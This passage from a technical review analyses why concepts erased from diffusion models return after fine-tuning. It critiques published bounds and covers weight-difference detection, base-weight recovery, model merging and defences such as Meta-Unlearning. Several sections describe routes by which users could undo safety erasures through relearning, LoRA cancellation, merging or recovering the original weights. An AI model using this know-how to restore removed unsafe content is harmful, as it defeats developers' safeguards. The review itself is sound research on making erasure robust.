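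The erased concept is a subspace $\mathcal{C}$, a set of directions in the space of pictures. If golf balls took up a single direction, $\mathcal{C}$ would be a line, and a picture's position along it would measure how much golf ball the picture contained. The projection $P_\mathcal{C}$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in $\mathcal{C}$ and discards the rest. Suriyakumar and colleagues define successful erasure as $P_\mathcal{C}W = 0$, which means the output of the matrix $W$ has no component in $\mathcal{C}$.

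Fine-tuning then produces gradients, and the directions they span form a second subspace, $\mathcal{S}$, with projection $P_\mathcal{S}$. The overlap between the two is

$$\gamma(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{C}) = \lambda_{\min}(P_\mathcal{S}P_\mathcal{C}P_\mathcal{S})$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. The gradient bound puts a floor under the part of the fine-tuning gradient that falls inside the erased subspace:

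$$\|P_\mathcal{C}\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t\|_F \;\geq\; 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{C})}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The weight-change bound does the same for the resulting change $\Delta W$ in the matrix:

$$\|P_\mathcal{C}\Delta W\|_F \;\geq\; \frac{2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{C})}}{\alpha_t\lambda^{\mathcal{C}}_{\max} + (1-\alpha_t)}$$

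where $\lambda^{\mathcal{C}}_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the new pictures along any direction in $\mathcal{C}$.

Suppose $\mathcal{C}$ and $\mathcal{S}$ are lines 80 degrees apart. Their overlap is $\cos^2 80° = 0.030$. With $\alpha_t = 0.5$, the gradient bound is about 0.25. The weight-change bound is about 0.45 if the new pictures have a variance of 0.1 along $\mathcal{C}$, and about 0.16 if the variance is 2.

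So the bound is higher when the new pictures hardly vary in the concept's direction. The loss is bowl-shaped, and its curvature in any direction depends on how much the noisy pictures vary there. Where the curvature is low, the same initial slope means the minimum is further away. Noise adds curvature in every direction, so the contrast is greatest when there is little noise. At $\alpha_t = 0.9$ the two figures become 0.58 and 0.06. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that low-variance directions are highly sensitive to reactivation, and that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the overlap is not zero.

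### Where the theorem falls short

The definition of the overlap is much stricter than the word suggests. The matrix $P_\mathcal{S}P_\mathcal{C}P_\mathcal{S}$ sends every direction orthogonal to $\mathcal{S}$ to zero, so its smallest eigenvalue on the whole space is zero unless $\mathcal{S}$ fills that space. The 0.030 in the example is the smallest eigenvalue on $\mathcal{S}$ alone. Even with this restriction, $\gamma$ is positive only if every direction in $\mathcal{S}$ has some component in $\mathcal{C}$, which is impossible if $\mathcal{S}$ has more dimensions than $\mathcal{C}$. For example, if $\mathcal{C}$ is a line and $\mathcal{S}$ is a plane that contains it, the fine-tuning covers the concept completely. But the plane also contains a direction orthogonal to the line, so $\gamma = 0$ and both bounds are vacuous. The bounds would apply to a set of furniture pictures only if nothing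 in their gradients were unrelated to golf balls.

Noise makes the condition even harder to meet. Each training example's gradient contains fresh random noise, which can point in any direction. Strictly speaking, the gradients therefore span the whole space, and $\gamma$ is zero for any concept that occupies only part of it.

The lemma in the appendix that supports the weight-change bound yields only half the published bound, or about 0.22 and 0.08 in the example. The lemma is also stated for any update inside $\mathcal{C}$, which cannot be right, because a user can make an update as small as they like by lowering the learning rate. The proof covers only a single step of the ideal size.

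None of this means that the gradient inside $\mathcal{C}$ is small. Because the model is linear, its gradient has an exact formula:

$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t = 2\left(W\Sigma_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I\right), \qquad \Sigma_t = \alpha_t\Sigma + (1-\alpha_t)I$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the new pictures and $I$ the identity matrix. Setting $P_\mathcal{C}W = 0$ leaves

$$P_\mathcal{C}\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_\mathcal{C}$$

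The formula no longer depends on the new pictures. In the example, the gradient inside $\mathcal{C}$ has size 1.41, not 0.25, and would have that size whatever pictures the user chose. The theorem therefore understates the gradient, and its link between resurgence and overlap comes from how the proof bounds the gradient, not from the model.

### Which way the gradient points

The bounds also show how large the movement inside $\mathcal{C}$ must be, but not where it leads. That depends on what the best possible matrix does along $\mathcal{C}$. If the pictures never vary in that direction, anything that appears there is noise, so the matrix should predict $x_t/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. At $\alpha_t = 0.5$, a model that had never seen a golf ball would have a weight of 1.41 along $\mathcal{C}$, but the erased model has a weight of zero, so it treats everything there as part of the picture and leaves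 the noise in.

More generally, for pictures with variance $\lambda$ along $\mathcal{C}$ that is uncorrelated with their other features, the best weight is

$$w = \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\alpha_t\lambda + (1-\alpha_t)}$$

If the original model was trained on pictures with a variance of 2, its weight was 0.47. Fine-tuning the erased model on pictures with a variance of 0.1 raises its weight from zero, past 0.47, to 1.29, which is much closer to the weight of a model that has never seen the concept than to the original weight. Fine-tuning with a large gradient inside $\mathcal{C}$ can therefore end up removing the golf ball more cleanly than the erasure did.

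A different definition of erasure rescues the idea that overlap matters. Let erasure give the matrix the weight of the never-trained model, $P_\mathcal{C}W = P_\mathcal{C}/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. The gradient inside $\mathcal{C}$ is then

$$P_\mathcal{C}\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t = \frac{2\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\,P_\mathcal{C}\Sigma$$

It is zero unless the new pictures vary along $\mathcal{C}$, and grows when they do. In the example, it lowers the weight from 1.41 towards the original 0.47. The table compares the size of the weight change along $\mathcal{C}$ under each calculation, with $\alpha_t = 0.5$.

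| | Variance 0.1 | Variance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Published lower bound | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Lower bound the proof supports | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Exact change after full training, from a weight of zero | 1.29 | 0.47 |
| Exact change after full training, from the never-trained weight | 0.13 | 0.94 |

The advice about low-variance directions therefore reverses with the starting point, because these directions change most if erasure leaves a weight of zero, but least if it leaves the model as though it had never seen the concept.

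Research on language models also suggests that low-variance directions are the safer ones. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, split the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, into directions ordered by variance. For each direction $k$ they measured how much of the change made by unlearning a relearning attack then reversed. Their linearised theory gives

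$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance in that direction, $T$ the number of relearning steps and $c$ a positive constant. High-variance directions recover within a few steps, and low-variance ones barely move in the same time. In the model itself, recovery in the high-variance directions often exceeded 90%.

Xiao and colleagues then tested the theory by confining the erasure largely to low-variance directions. They made a model unlearn a body of knowledge, retrained it on 80% of that knowledge and tested it on the rest. With one existing unlearning method, retraining raised accuracy by 17.0 percentage points, from 20.2% to 37.2%. With the restriction added, accuracy rose by only 5.7 points, from 25.9% to 31.6%, so the restricted model finished lower despite starting higher. The retraining used material from the erased subject, so the result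 concerns relearning and not resurgence.

For image models, Aladawi and colleagues propose a condition that does take direction into account. It compares the gradient of the user's fine-tuning loss with the gradient of the erasure loss, and holds that erasure comes undone when their product is positive:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} > 0$$

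The sign appears to be wrong. A small step of size $\eta$ against the fine-tuning gradient changes the erasure loss by $-\eta$ times this product, so a positive product strengthens the erasure and a negative one weakens it. With the sign corrected, the condition is close to a definition of resurgence. A developer could calculate the product for a given set of pictures, but the condition doesn't explain why it is so often negative for pictures without the concept.

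### Erasure that never settles

Yuan and colleagues start from the loss that the developer minimises during erasure. It has one term for pictures the model should keep and one for pictures it should forget. Gradient-ascent methods simply reverse the sign of the ordinary training loss on the unwanted pictures, so this term has no minimum and can fall forever. For methods such as SalUn and EraseDiff, the loss is roughly

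$$L = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{keep}}\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t\,|\,c_r)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\|\epsilon^{s}_\theta(x_t\,|\,c'_r) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t\,|\,c_u)\|^2$$

where $c_r$ is a prompt for something to keep, $c_u$ the prompt for the erased concept, $c'_r$ a harmless substitute and $\beta$ a balancing weight. The superscript $s$ means that the model treats its own prediction as a fixed target at each step. Yuan and colleagues argue that this target is often meaningless. When there is little noise, a Van Gogh still looks like a Van Gogh, and asking the model to denoise it as an abstract painting gives no consistent answer to learn.

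In the rest of the argument, the original model sits at a local minimum of the loss. Erasure pushes the weights away from that minimum, while the term that preserves other images keeps them nearby. Because the erasure term never converges, the weights stop partway up the slope without reaching a new minimum. Ordinary fine-tuning drops the erasure term, so the weights return to the original minimum.

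The evidence for this is indirect. With one gradient-ascent method, a small model's pictures of its erased class became unrecognisable after 2,050 steps, which is consistent with a loss that has no minimum. The benefit of longer erasure is also consistent with this explanation, but it varied by class. Doubling SalUn's erasure from 10,000 to 20,000 steps cut the peak return of airplanes from 27.7% to 4.2% but barely changed that of cats.

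They also measured convergence by prompting the model for Van Gogh throughout the harmless training and counting how often it drew the substitute style, Abstractionism. Their own method, DiMUM, trains the model on harmless pictures labelled with the erased prompt. For models with 5,000 steps of erasure, the lowest share was 91% for DiMUM, 40% for SalUn, 35% for SHS and 0% for EraseDiff. The methods ranked in roughly the same order for resisting Van Gogh's return. However, a model that draws abstract paintings is mostly not drawing Van Goghs, so this measure of convergence is close to a second measure of resistance.

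Two of the paper's own cases fit the explanation badly. DiMUM's image quality got worse between 2,000 and 5,000 steps, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the model not having reached its new minimum yet. But that unconverged model resisted Van Gogh's return best. The second case is ESD, whose target doesn't move because it comes from a frozen model. Nothing in ESD's published loss explicitly holds the weights near the original, but harmless training still undid its erasure.

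The explanation also leaves out why fine-tuning would move the weights back toward their old values. If the fine-tuning data contain no Van Gogh, many settings of the weights should fit them equally well, some that can produce his style and some that cannot. Fine-tuning would push the weights back only if the erasure also made the model worse at something those data do cover. Repairing that damage may then restore the old weights, and the concept with them.

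The image quality scores partly support this version. After 1,000 steps of erasure, the three methods that harmless training fully reversed had FIDs between 52 and 71 (lower is better), while SalUn, SHS and DiMUM had FIDs between 43 and 49. The pattern is imperfect, since DiMUM had a worse FID than SalUn after 5,000 steps but still resisted relearning better. Yuan and colleagues never measured the distance between the weights, so they did not test whether the weights move back.

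### What each account predicts for UCE

UCE is hard to explain with either account because its erasure survives most harmless training but fails when the training images show the erased concept. The matrix model doesn't include the prompt or how the weights were edited, so it can't explain why UCE would outlast ESD. Suriyakumar and colleagues explain UCE's strength with a conjecture instead of the theorem. They suggest that mapping a concept directly to a broader one is harder to undo than MACE's edit to the surrounding words. Their main experiment also tested UCE more harshly, since it trained every weight of the UCE models but only LoRAs on the others.

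Yuan and colleagues' account supports conflicting predictions about whether UCE's edit will last. The edit is the exact minimum of UCE's objective, so it converges as fully as any edit can, which suggests it should last. But that objective concerns the keys and values of words, not the prediction of noise, and its preservation terms hold the weights close to the original, which should make the edit fragile. Their experiments didn't include UCE, so they don't settle the question.

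The overlap between the user's captions and the erased word explains UCE's record better than either account, and neither account includes it. UCE also fits what Gao and colleagues describe in image classifiers, where much of the apparent forgetting comes from a misalignment between the network's internal features and its output, and the features remain largely intact.

### Layers and similar pictures

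The linear model has only one matrix, so it can't show which layers a developer should edit. Yuan and colleagues' account suggests that what matters is whether the user's training can move the edited weights back. LoRA training complicates that idea because it freezes the edited weights. It can reverse the erasure only by adding an update that cancels it, and a small LoRA can cancel only a low-rank part. Harmless LoRA training nevertheless brought back most of the faces that ESD had erased, and in Li and colleagues' tests a LoRA of rank 4 was enough to restore Van Gogh's style to most models. The behaviour can apparently return even when the old weights are not fully restored.

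Experiments show that the choice of layers to edit affects how much an erased concept returns. When Suriyakumar and colleagues erased a single celebrity or Iron Man with ESD, editing the cross-attention layers did most to limit resurgence, and editing every layer added little. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that the type of concept also matters, because a style is spread across many layers that fine-tuning has to reactivate together, whereas an object is more concentrated and returns with less data. That would explain why golf balls returned to their ESD-u model sooner than Van Gogh's style did, but they did not measure where either concept lies in the network.

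The accounts differ most clearly over which fine-tuning pictures are likely to bring a concept back. In the linear model with the revised definition of erasure, they are pictures that vary in the same directions as the concept. For Yuan and colleagues, they are pictures like those the original model already handled well, because these pull the weights towards the old minimum. Harmless fine-tuning on a different domain restored far less than fine-tuning within the domain, which supports the linear model. But Yuan and colleagues' SalUn models drew the erased cats more often after further training on the original training photographs of other classes (81.3% at the peak) than on new photographs of those classes (69.1%), which supports their account. However, the original set was five times larger, which may explain the difference.

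The kind of similarity between concepts may also matter. Aladawi and colleagues gave an ESD-u model with golf balls erased 100 further steps of erasure, keeping the changes out of directions that a set of reference objects used inside the network. When the reference objects were table-tennis balls, pearls, marbles and eggs, golf balls returned only after the model had trained on four new concepts. When they were tennis balls, footballs and basketballs, golf balls returned after two. Without the extra steps, golf balls returned after one. These are single runs, and tennis balls are also round, but the result suggests that similar appearance matters more than shared category. Suriyakumar and colleagues ranked their fine-tuning concepts by CLIP similarity, which mixes appearance and category, and this may be one reason why similarity made so little difference within a domain.

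## Comparing and merging the weights of erased and original models

Yuan and colleagues assume that erasure leaves a model close to where it started, so that later training can pull it back. The erasure update shows how far the model really moved. For a single layer, the update's relative size is

$$\frac{\|\Delta W_{\text{erase}}\|_F}{\|W_{\text{original}}\|_F}$$

A value of 0.01 means the change is 1% as large as the layer. A layer the developer did not change has a value of exactly zero.

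### How far erasure moves a model

Papers on erasure rarely report this ratio. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated it for more than a dozen erasure methods but give only the smallest value they found in any edited layer, about 0.0001 (0.01%). Most edits may be much larger.

Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared whole models by the plain distance between their weights. They used concept ablation to remove up to twelve styles or objects from a version of Stable Diffusion. Erasing several concepts together moved the weights about as far as erasing one. Erasing them one after another moved the weights further with each erasure, and the model soon lost the ability to draw unrelated things. The weights still moved much further under sequential erasure when both procedures used 2,100 steps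 to erase six concepts, so extra training wasn't the cause.

Weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning provide a baseline for comparison. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, measured LoRA fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from a model-sharing site. In a typical layer, the root-mean-square change works out at about 0.00035 per weight. If we assume a typical weight size of 0.03, that is a change of about 1%. This was enough to alter the pictures a good deal, with an LPIPS distance of 0.514 from the original model's pictures for the same prompts.

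Erasure updates can be small partly because many methods edit only a small part of the model. ESD-x and UCE, for example, change only the cross-attention layers. If these layers hold a twentieth of the model's total squared weight and each changes by 4%, the model as a whole changes by only 0.9%.

UCE's update also has a very simple form. For one erased word $c$ with replacement $c^*$, subtracting the old matrix from UCE's solution leaves

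$$\Delta W = W^{\text{old}}(c^*-c)\,c^{T}M^{-1}, \qquad M = cc^{T} + \sum_{P} c_jc_j^{T}$$

This is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one and can change the layer's output in only one direction. The change is also small if the word and its replacement have similar embeddings, since $c^*-c$ is then short.

Terms that preserve quality discourage large moves in a less direct way. Lee and colleagues approximate the change in a model's error $L$ on the concepts it should keep, and bound it by

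$$|L(\theta_{\text{erased}})-L(\theta_{\text{original}})| \le \|\nabla L\|\,\|\Delta\theta\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\|H\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the erasure update for the whole model, and $\nabla L$ and $H$ are the slope and curvature of the error at the original weights. Both should be small in a well-trained model, so a short move does little harm. When Lee and colleagues nudged the weights at random, they found that the error surface was indeed nearly flat close to the original and more curved further away. A developer who penalises errors on other concepts therefore tends to get a model that has stayed nearby.

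Some methods penalise the distance between the erased and original weights. For example, *Separable Multi-Concept Erasure from Diffusion Models* (2024) adds the size of the update to the loss. UCE's preservation term instead penalises changes to the outputs for protected words, which can make the update larger. Suppose the embeddings of "golf ball" and a protected word have a cosine similarity of 0.9. An edit that fully redirects "golf ball" without changing the output for the protected word can act only on the part of the "golf ball" embedding that is perpendicular to the protected word's. It must be at least $1/\sqrt{1-0.9^2}$, or about 2.3, times as large as the smallest edit that would redirect "golf ball" if no word were protected.

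### Why distance is a poor guide to forgetting

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a toy experiment with the concept "cat". Halving the weights in the cross-attention matrices, a relative change of 0.5, had a negligible effect on the generated cats, while a small rotation of the matrices clearly changed them. The experiment covers only one concept, but the attention formula allows more extreme cases.

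| Change to the weights | Relative size | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse every sign in both $W_Q$ and $W_K$ | 2.00 | None |
| Halve the cross-attention matrices | 0.50 | "Cat" barely changes |
| Remove a layer's response to one of 768 equally strong input directions | 0.036 | The layer ignores that direction completely |

Reversing the signs has no effect because the queries and keys both change sign, which leaves their products unchanged. In the last case, the relative size is $1/\sqrt{768}$, where 768 is the length of the text embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

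The distance between the original and erased weights therefore doesn't prove whether the model still has knowledge of a concept. The edit in the last row destroys all the information that one layer stored about one direction, but other layers may still contain what the model needs to draw the object.

When a long series of edits does remove a concept, it may also remove much else. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used UCE to erase 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. Afterwards, a classifier recognised none of them in the model's pictures. It also recognised none of the 100 celebrities that the model was supposed to keep, whereas it recognised them in 70.6% of the original model's pictures of them. The CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 26.52 to 13.15.

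They attribute the damage partly to edits that reinforce one another. The sum of 100 equal-sized updates is 10 times as large as a single update if they point in unrelated directions, but 100 times as large if they all point the same way. Edits that share a replacement, such as "a person", are likely to overlap. Lee and colleagues likewise found that concept ablation produced highly correlated updates for different concepts with the same replacement. Wu and colleagues' method reduces this overlap. After 100 erasures, the classifier still recognised the celebrities to be kept in 65.9% of pictures and the erased ones in only 3.5%.

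### What the difference between the models reveals

Erasure updates can be small, but they can still be used to identify the erased concepts. Deng and colleagues built TRACER, a program that identifies these concepts by comparing an erased model with its original. In the main test, TRACER selected from 1,000 object names and was not given the number of erased objects. The test covered 50 combinations of model, erasure method and number of erased objects, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. TRACER identified the exact set every time in 47 combinations and 94% of the time in the other three. For painting styles, its lowest score was 92%, when ESD had erased ten styles together.

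Comparing the models' pictures was much less informative. When ESD had erased five objects, a search for the concepts whose pictures had changed most found only 16.2% of them, even when given the number of erased objects, while TRACER found them all. Erasure often changes pictures of neighbouring concepts too, so the target is hard to identify from the pictures alone.

The near-perfect scores warrant some caution. For five objects erased with ConceptPrune, Deng and colleagues report the exact set in 100% of cases but the correct number of objects in only 98%. An exact set always has the correct number, so the two figures can't describe the same models. The researchers also left out settings in which erasure worked poorly or damaged the model, and they excluded faces because the methods they tried harmed other content. The results therefore apply to fairly clean erasures of objects and styles.

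TRACER needs the original weights, and it identifies what the developer tried to erase, not what remains in the erased model. It worked on single objects erased with AdvUnlearn, a method that largely withstood Li and colleagues' LoRA training. A concept can therefore be easy to identify from the weight changes but still hard to restore. The finding matters more for secrecy than for relearning, because a developer who publishes both models may reveal what it removed. This could be awkward if the removals were meant to protect particular artists.

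### Recovering the original weights

Reversing the erasure update restores the original model exactly, which is useful to a developer who wants to undo an erasure later. *Separable Multi-Concept Erasure from Diffusion Models* keeps a separate update for each concept so that the developer can reverse one and leave the rest. An outsider can't calculate the update without the original model.

Horwitz and colleagues found a way around this for LoRA fine-tunes. Their method takes several models fine-tuned from the same private base, each with its LoRA added into the weights, and looks for a single set of base weights from which every model differs by only a low-rank matrix. Countless possible bases would fit one model, but each additional model rules more of them out.

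With five fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method recovered the base model almost perfectly. The LPIPS distance from the original model's images was 0.514 for a single fine-tune and 0.009 for the recovered model. With six LoRAs of ranks from 8 to 100, recovery was slightly worse, at 0.073. The language model Mistral 7B needed more fine-tunes, and the experiments used eight or twelve, depending on the stage of training.

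The attacker needs several models that each differ from the same base by a low-rank update. The method doesn't cover models whose owners retrained every weight, which Horwitz and colleagues say is probably the hardest case. They didn't test it on concept erasure, and a single erased release wouldn't meet the requirements. If users fine-tuned that release with LoRAs and published the resulting models, the method would recover the erased model, their shared base.

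A developer who published several versions of one private model, each with a different concept erased, would come closer to meeting the conditions. The risk would be greatest with closed-form edits such as UCE's, which have low rank when they remove only a few concepts. But the method recovers whatever the versions have in common, so if the same edit had erased golf balls from all of them, the recovered base would lack golf balls too.

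### LoRAs trained on the original model

Adding a LoRA made for the original to an erased model of the same architecture gives

$$W_{\text{erased}} + BA = (W_{\text{original}} + BA) + \Delta W_{\text{erase}}$$

The result is the fine-tuned original with the erasure update added. If that update is small and mostly affects one concept, the LoRA should work much as it did before. Whether it also brings back the erased concept depends on which of the two changes has the greater effect on that concept.

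For example, a hobbyist might have trained a LoRA on the original model to draw one particular golf ball in response to a rare string of characters. UCE redirects the words "golf ball", so its edit might hardly affect the rare string, and the LoRA could still use the layers that can draw the ball. ESD-u changes many of those layers, which leaves less of the original drawing ability for the LoRA to use. It is also unclear how much information about golf balls the LoRA contains. The original model could already draw them, so the training may have stored only what was special about this one.

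Erasure with task vectors suggests that such a LoRA would still contain something useful. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model and the model it came from. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, fine-tune a model on the concept they want to remove and then subtract the result:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{erased}} = \theta_{\text{original}} - \alpha\tau$$

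Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the erasure. The original model can usually generate the concept already, yet subtracting the weight changes from further fine-tuning on the concept suppresses it. The vector must therefore contain more than the details of a few training images.

Erasing a concept by subtracting a task vector doesn't depend on a particular prompt. Pham and colleagues tested this on a small model of handwritten digits whose "prompt" was a list of eight numbers. They erased the digit 0 and searched a grid of prompts for the one most likely to bring it back. When they fine-tuned the model to draw other digits in response to the prompt for 0, some other prompts still produced a 0. Subtracting a task vector lowered the highest probability of a 0 that they could find. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, task vectors also resisted searches for new inputs much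 better than UCE and ESD-x did.

The same algebra suggests that users who can edit the weights could partly reverse the erasure. A LoRA trained on the original model with pictures of the erased concept is roughly a low-rank version of $\tau$, so adding it to $\theta_{\text{original}} - \alpha\tau$ should cancel part of the $-\alpha\tau$ term. How much it cancels would depend on $\alpha$ and on how similar the user's training was to the developer's.

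These expectations come from the algebra, not from tests of LoRAs on erased models. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) describes SPM's erasing adapters as easy to transfer because of their LoRA-style design. This makes it plausible that an adapter for restoring a concept would also transfer, but doesn't show how often it would work.

### What survives when users merge models

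Each equal-weight merge with an unerased relative halves the erasure update, so a quarter remains after two merges and an eighth after three. Several parts of the model make it unlikely that the concept returns in the same proportions.

The softmax in the attention formula is one of them. In an invented example, a patch of the picture divides its attention between "golf ball" and one other word. Erasure lowers the score for "golf ball" from 8 to −2, while the other word's score stays at 0. If only $W_K$ changes, averaging the matrices averages the scores, so an equal merge gives "golf ball" a score of 3, which is still enough for 95% of the attention.

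ESD behaves differently because it trains the model to move away from the concept. Suppose the prompt "golf ball" moves the original's prediction by one unit towards golf balls and the erased model's by $\eta$ units away from them. If averaging weights has roughly the same effect as averaging predictions, a merge in which the erased model has share $k$ moves by

$$(1-k) - k\eta = 1 - k(1+\eta)$$

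A positive result means that the prompt still favours golf balls. The table compares the two examples.

| Erased model's share of the merge | Attention to "golf ball" | Movement towards golf balls, ESD with $\eta=1$ | Movement towards golf balls, ESD with $\eta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| 75% | 62% | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| 25% | 99.6% | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 0% | 99.97% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

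With half of the update left, the attention example has recovered almost completely, while the stronger ESD erasure still pushes the picture away from golf balls. The two columns show why the same merge could undo one erasure and leave another working, but they can't be used to predict detection rates, because a real model combines many layers over many denoising steps.

Lee and colleagues tested the simplest merge, between a model and its own erased version. They moved the weights gradually from the original model's values to the erased model's. For many concepts, the pictures barely changed over a wide range of mixes. A classifier recognised the concept nearly 100% of the time until its accuracy dropped abruptly to zero, at a point that varied by concept.

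The abruptness is partly due to the classifier, which gives each picture a single label that a small change can switch. But the pictures themselves also stayed much the same until the threshold, so the classifier doesn't fully explain it. Accuracy stayed high for most of the shares tested, so an equal merge probably restores many of these concepts almost completely, though a concept with a low threshold would stay erased.

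The experiment merged the erased model with the original, but a hobbyist would normally merge an erased model with other people's fine-tunes. Those fine-tunes add their own weight changes, $\Delta W_i$, whose effect is hard to predict. A model trained on sports photographs might strengthen the return of golf balls, while one trained on watercolours might weaken it.

In Horwitz and colleagues' comparison, averaging five LoRA fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion reduced the mean squared distance from the original weights to about a quarter that of a single fine-tune. The LPIPS distance between its pictures and the original's fell only from 0.514 to 0.482. A merged model can therefore be much closer to the original in its weights and still produce quite different pictures. However, this experiment involved no erased concept, and LPIPS would register a change of composition even if both pictures contained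 a golf ball.

Lee and colleagues also merged models that each had a different concept erased. In one test with concept ablation, they erased six celebrities separately and merged the six models with TIES, which keeps only the largest changes from each model before averaging. A plain average would keep only a sixth of each celebrity's update, because the other five models had no erasure aimed at that person. The merged model still kept the celebrities erased, and it preserved other people better than erasing the six in sequence did.

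Merging therefore doesn't always bring a concept back, although this test was more favourable to erasure than a hobbyist's merge would be. TIES keeps the largest weight changes, and Lee and colleagues warn that the merging coefficients must be chosen carefully to keep every concept beyond its threshold. The six updates may also have reinforced one another, since erasures with the same replacement tend to change the weights in similar ways. Ordinary fine-tunes would not reinforce an erasure like this. The interpolation experiment suggests that merging an erased model with ordinary fine-tunes would bring the concept back, but this has not been measured.

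## Experiments on erasure designed to survive fine-tuning

Erasure usually counts as successful if the model no longer draws the concept when its developer finishes editing it. Since 2023, several groups have also required the concept to stay erased after users train the model further. Their methods reduce resurgence, in some cases by a lot. Deliberate relearning is harder to prevent, and most tests of it have been short.

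### Rehearsing the user's training

Zheng and Yeh's IMMA (2023) searches for starting weights that adapt badly to a chosen concept. Its inner loop trains the model on the concept, as a user would, and its outer loop changes the starting weights so that this training works less well. Li, Gu and colleagues explain in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (2025) that IMMA was meant to stop unauthorised personalisation but can also protect an erasure. *GIFT* (2025) also aims to immunise a model against malicious fine-tuning while retaining safe concepts.

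Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, combine this kind of rehearsal with ordinary erasure, and try to make relearning destructive. If a user trains the model on golf balls, it should get worse at drawing related things, such as other balls. Let $L_F$ be the usual noise-prediction loss on pictures of the erased concept and $L_R$ the same loss on pictures of things to keep. Each round of Meta-Unlearning then has four steps:

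1. Copy the current weights $\theta$ and train the copy briefly on the erased concept. With one step of size $\tau$, the copy becomes $\theta' = \theta - \tau\nabla L_F(\theta)$.
2. Score the copy with the meta objective, which is low when the copy has learned the concept badly and has become worse at everything else:
$$L_{\text{meta}} = -L_F(\theta') - \zeta\,[\,L_R(\theta') - L_R(\theta)\,]$$
3. Calculate how this score would change if the starting weights $\theta$ changed, following the effect back through the simulated training.
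4. Add the resulting gradient to that of an ordinary erasure method such as ESD, update $\theta$ and discard the copy.

With UCE, the developer makes the closed-form edit first and then runs the rounds without the ESD part.

For a small $\tau$, the meta objective is approximately

$$L_{\text{meta}} \approx -L_F(\theta) + \tau\,\|\nabla L_F(\theta)\|^2 + \tau\zeta\,\nabla L_F(\theta)^{\top}\nabla L_R(\theta)$$

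Minimising $-L_F$ is gradient ascent on $L_F$, so it strengthens the erasure. Minimising the squared gradient flattens the slope that a user's training would follow, which slows relearning. The product of the two gradients is smallest when they point in opposite directions, so that a training step that relearns golf balls also makes the model worse at the concepts it should keep.

Opposed gradients should also help against resurgence. A small step of harmless training changes $L_F$ by an amount proportional to the negative of the same gradient product. If the product is negative, $L_F$ rises, so training on related harmless pictures makes the model worse at the erased concept. Gao, Pang and colleagues tracked the product in one cross-attention layer and found that it fell over 100 steps, though with large fluctuations.

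### How much Meta-Unlearning delays relearning

Gao, Pang and colleagues added the objective to six erasures of a category of unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They retrained the models on pictures of that content for up to 300 steps, at a single learning rate. The objective helped most early in retraining. After 50 steps on the more varied of two training sets, the content appeared in 26.8% of pictures from a strongly erased ESD-u model and 3.5% of those from its protected version. After 300 steps, the figures were 33.8% and 26.8%.

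Part of the remaining gap existed before retraining, because the unprotected model started at 3.5% and the protected one at zero. With UCE, the protected model's rate rose more (from 1.4% to 25.4%) than the unprotected model's (from 16.9% to 36.6%). RECE benefited more from the protection, ending at 13.4% with it and 22.5% without. Overall, the method seems to protect against a user's first few dozen retraining steps and much less against later ones.

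Simulating more steps didn't lower the rate after retraining, which was 26.8% with one step, 28.2% with three and 32.4% with five, but it did improve image quality before retraining.

The self-destruction was also partly temporary. In a protected UCE model, images of an everyday concept closely related to the erased one were unrecognisable after one step of retraining. They improved over the next eleven steps, but their quality stayed low. A user who keeps training might therefore repair some of the damage meant to deter them.

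Protection against resurgence looks better. After 300 steps of fine-tuning on pictures of dogs, cats, desks, houses and trees, the unsafe content appeared in 26.8% of pictures from the ordinary UCE model and 4.2% of those from the protected one. For harmless concepts, the evidence consists of sample pictures. Gao, Pang and colleagues erased SpongeBob, Snoopy and the styles of Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan from SDXL, then retrained on each for 100 steps. The concepts reappeared in samples from the ordinary ESD models but not in those from the protected ones.

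### How ResAlign avoids computing the training path

ResAlign, the method of Li, Gu and colleagues, penalises whatever a simulated fine-tune would bring back:

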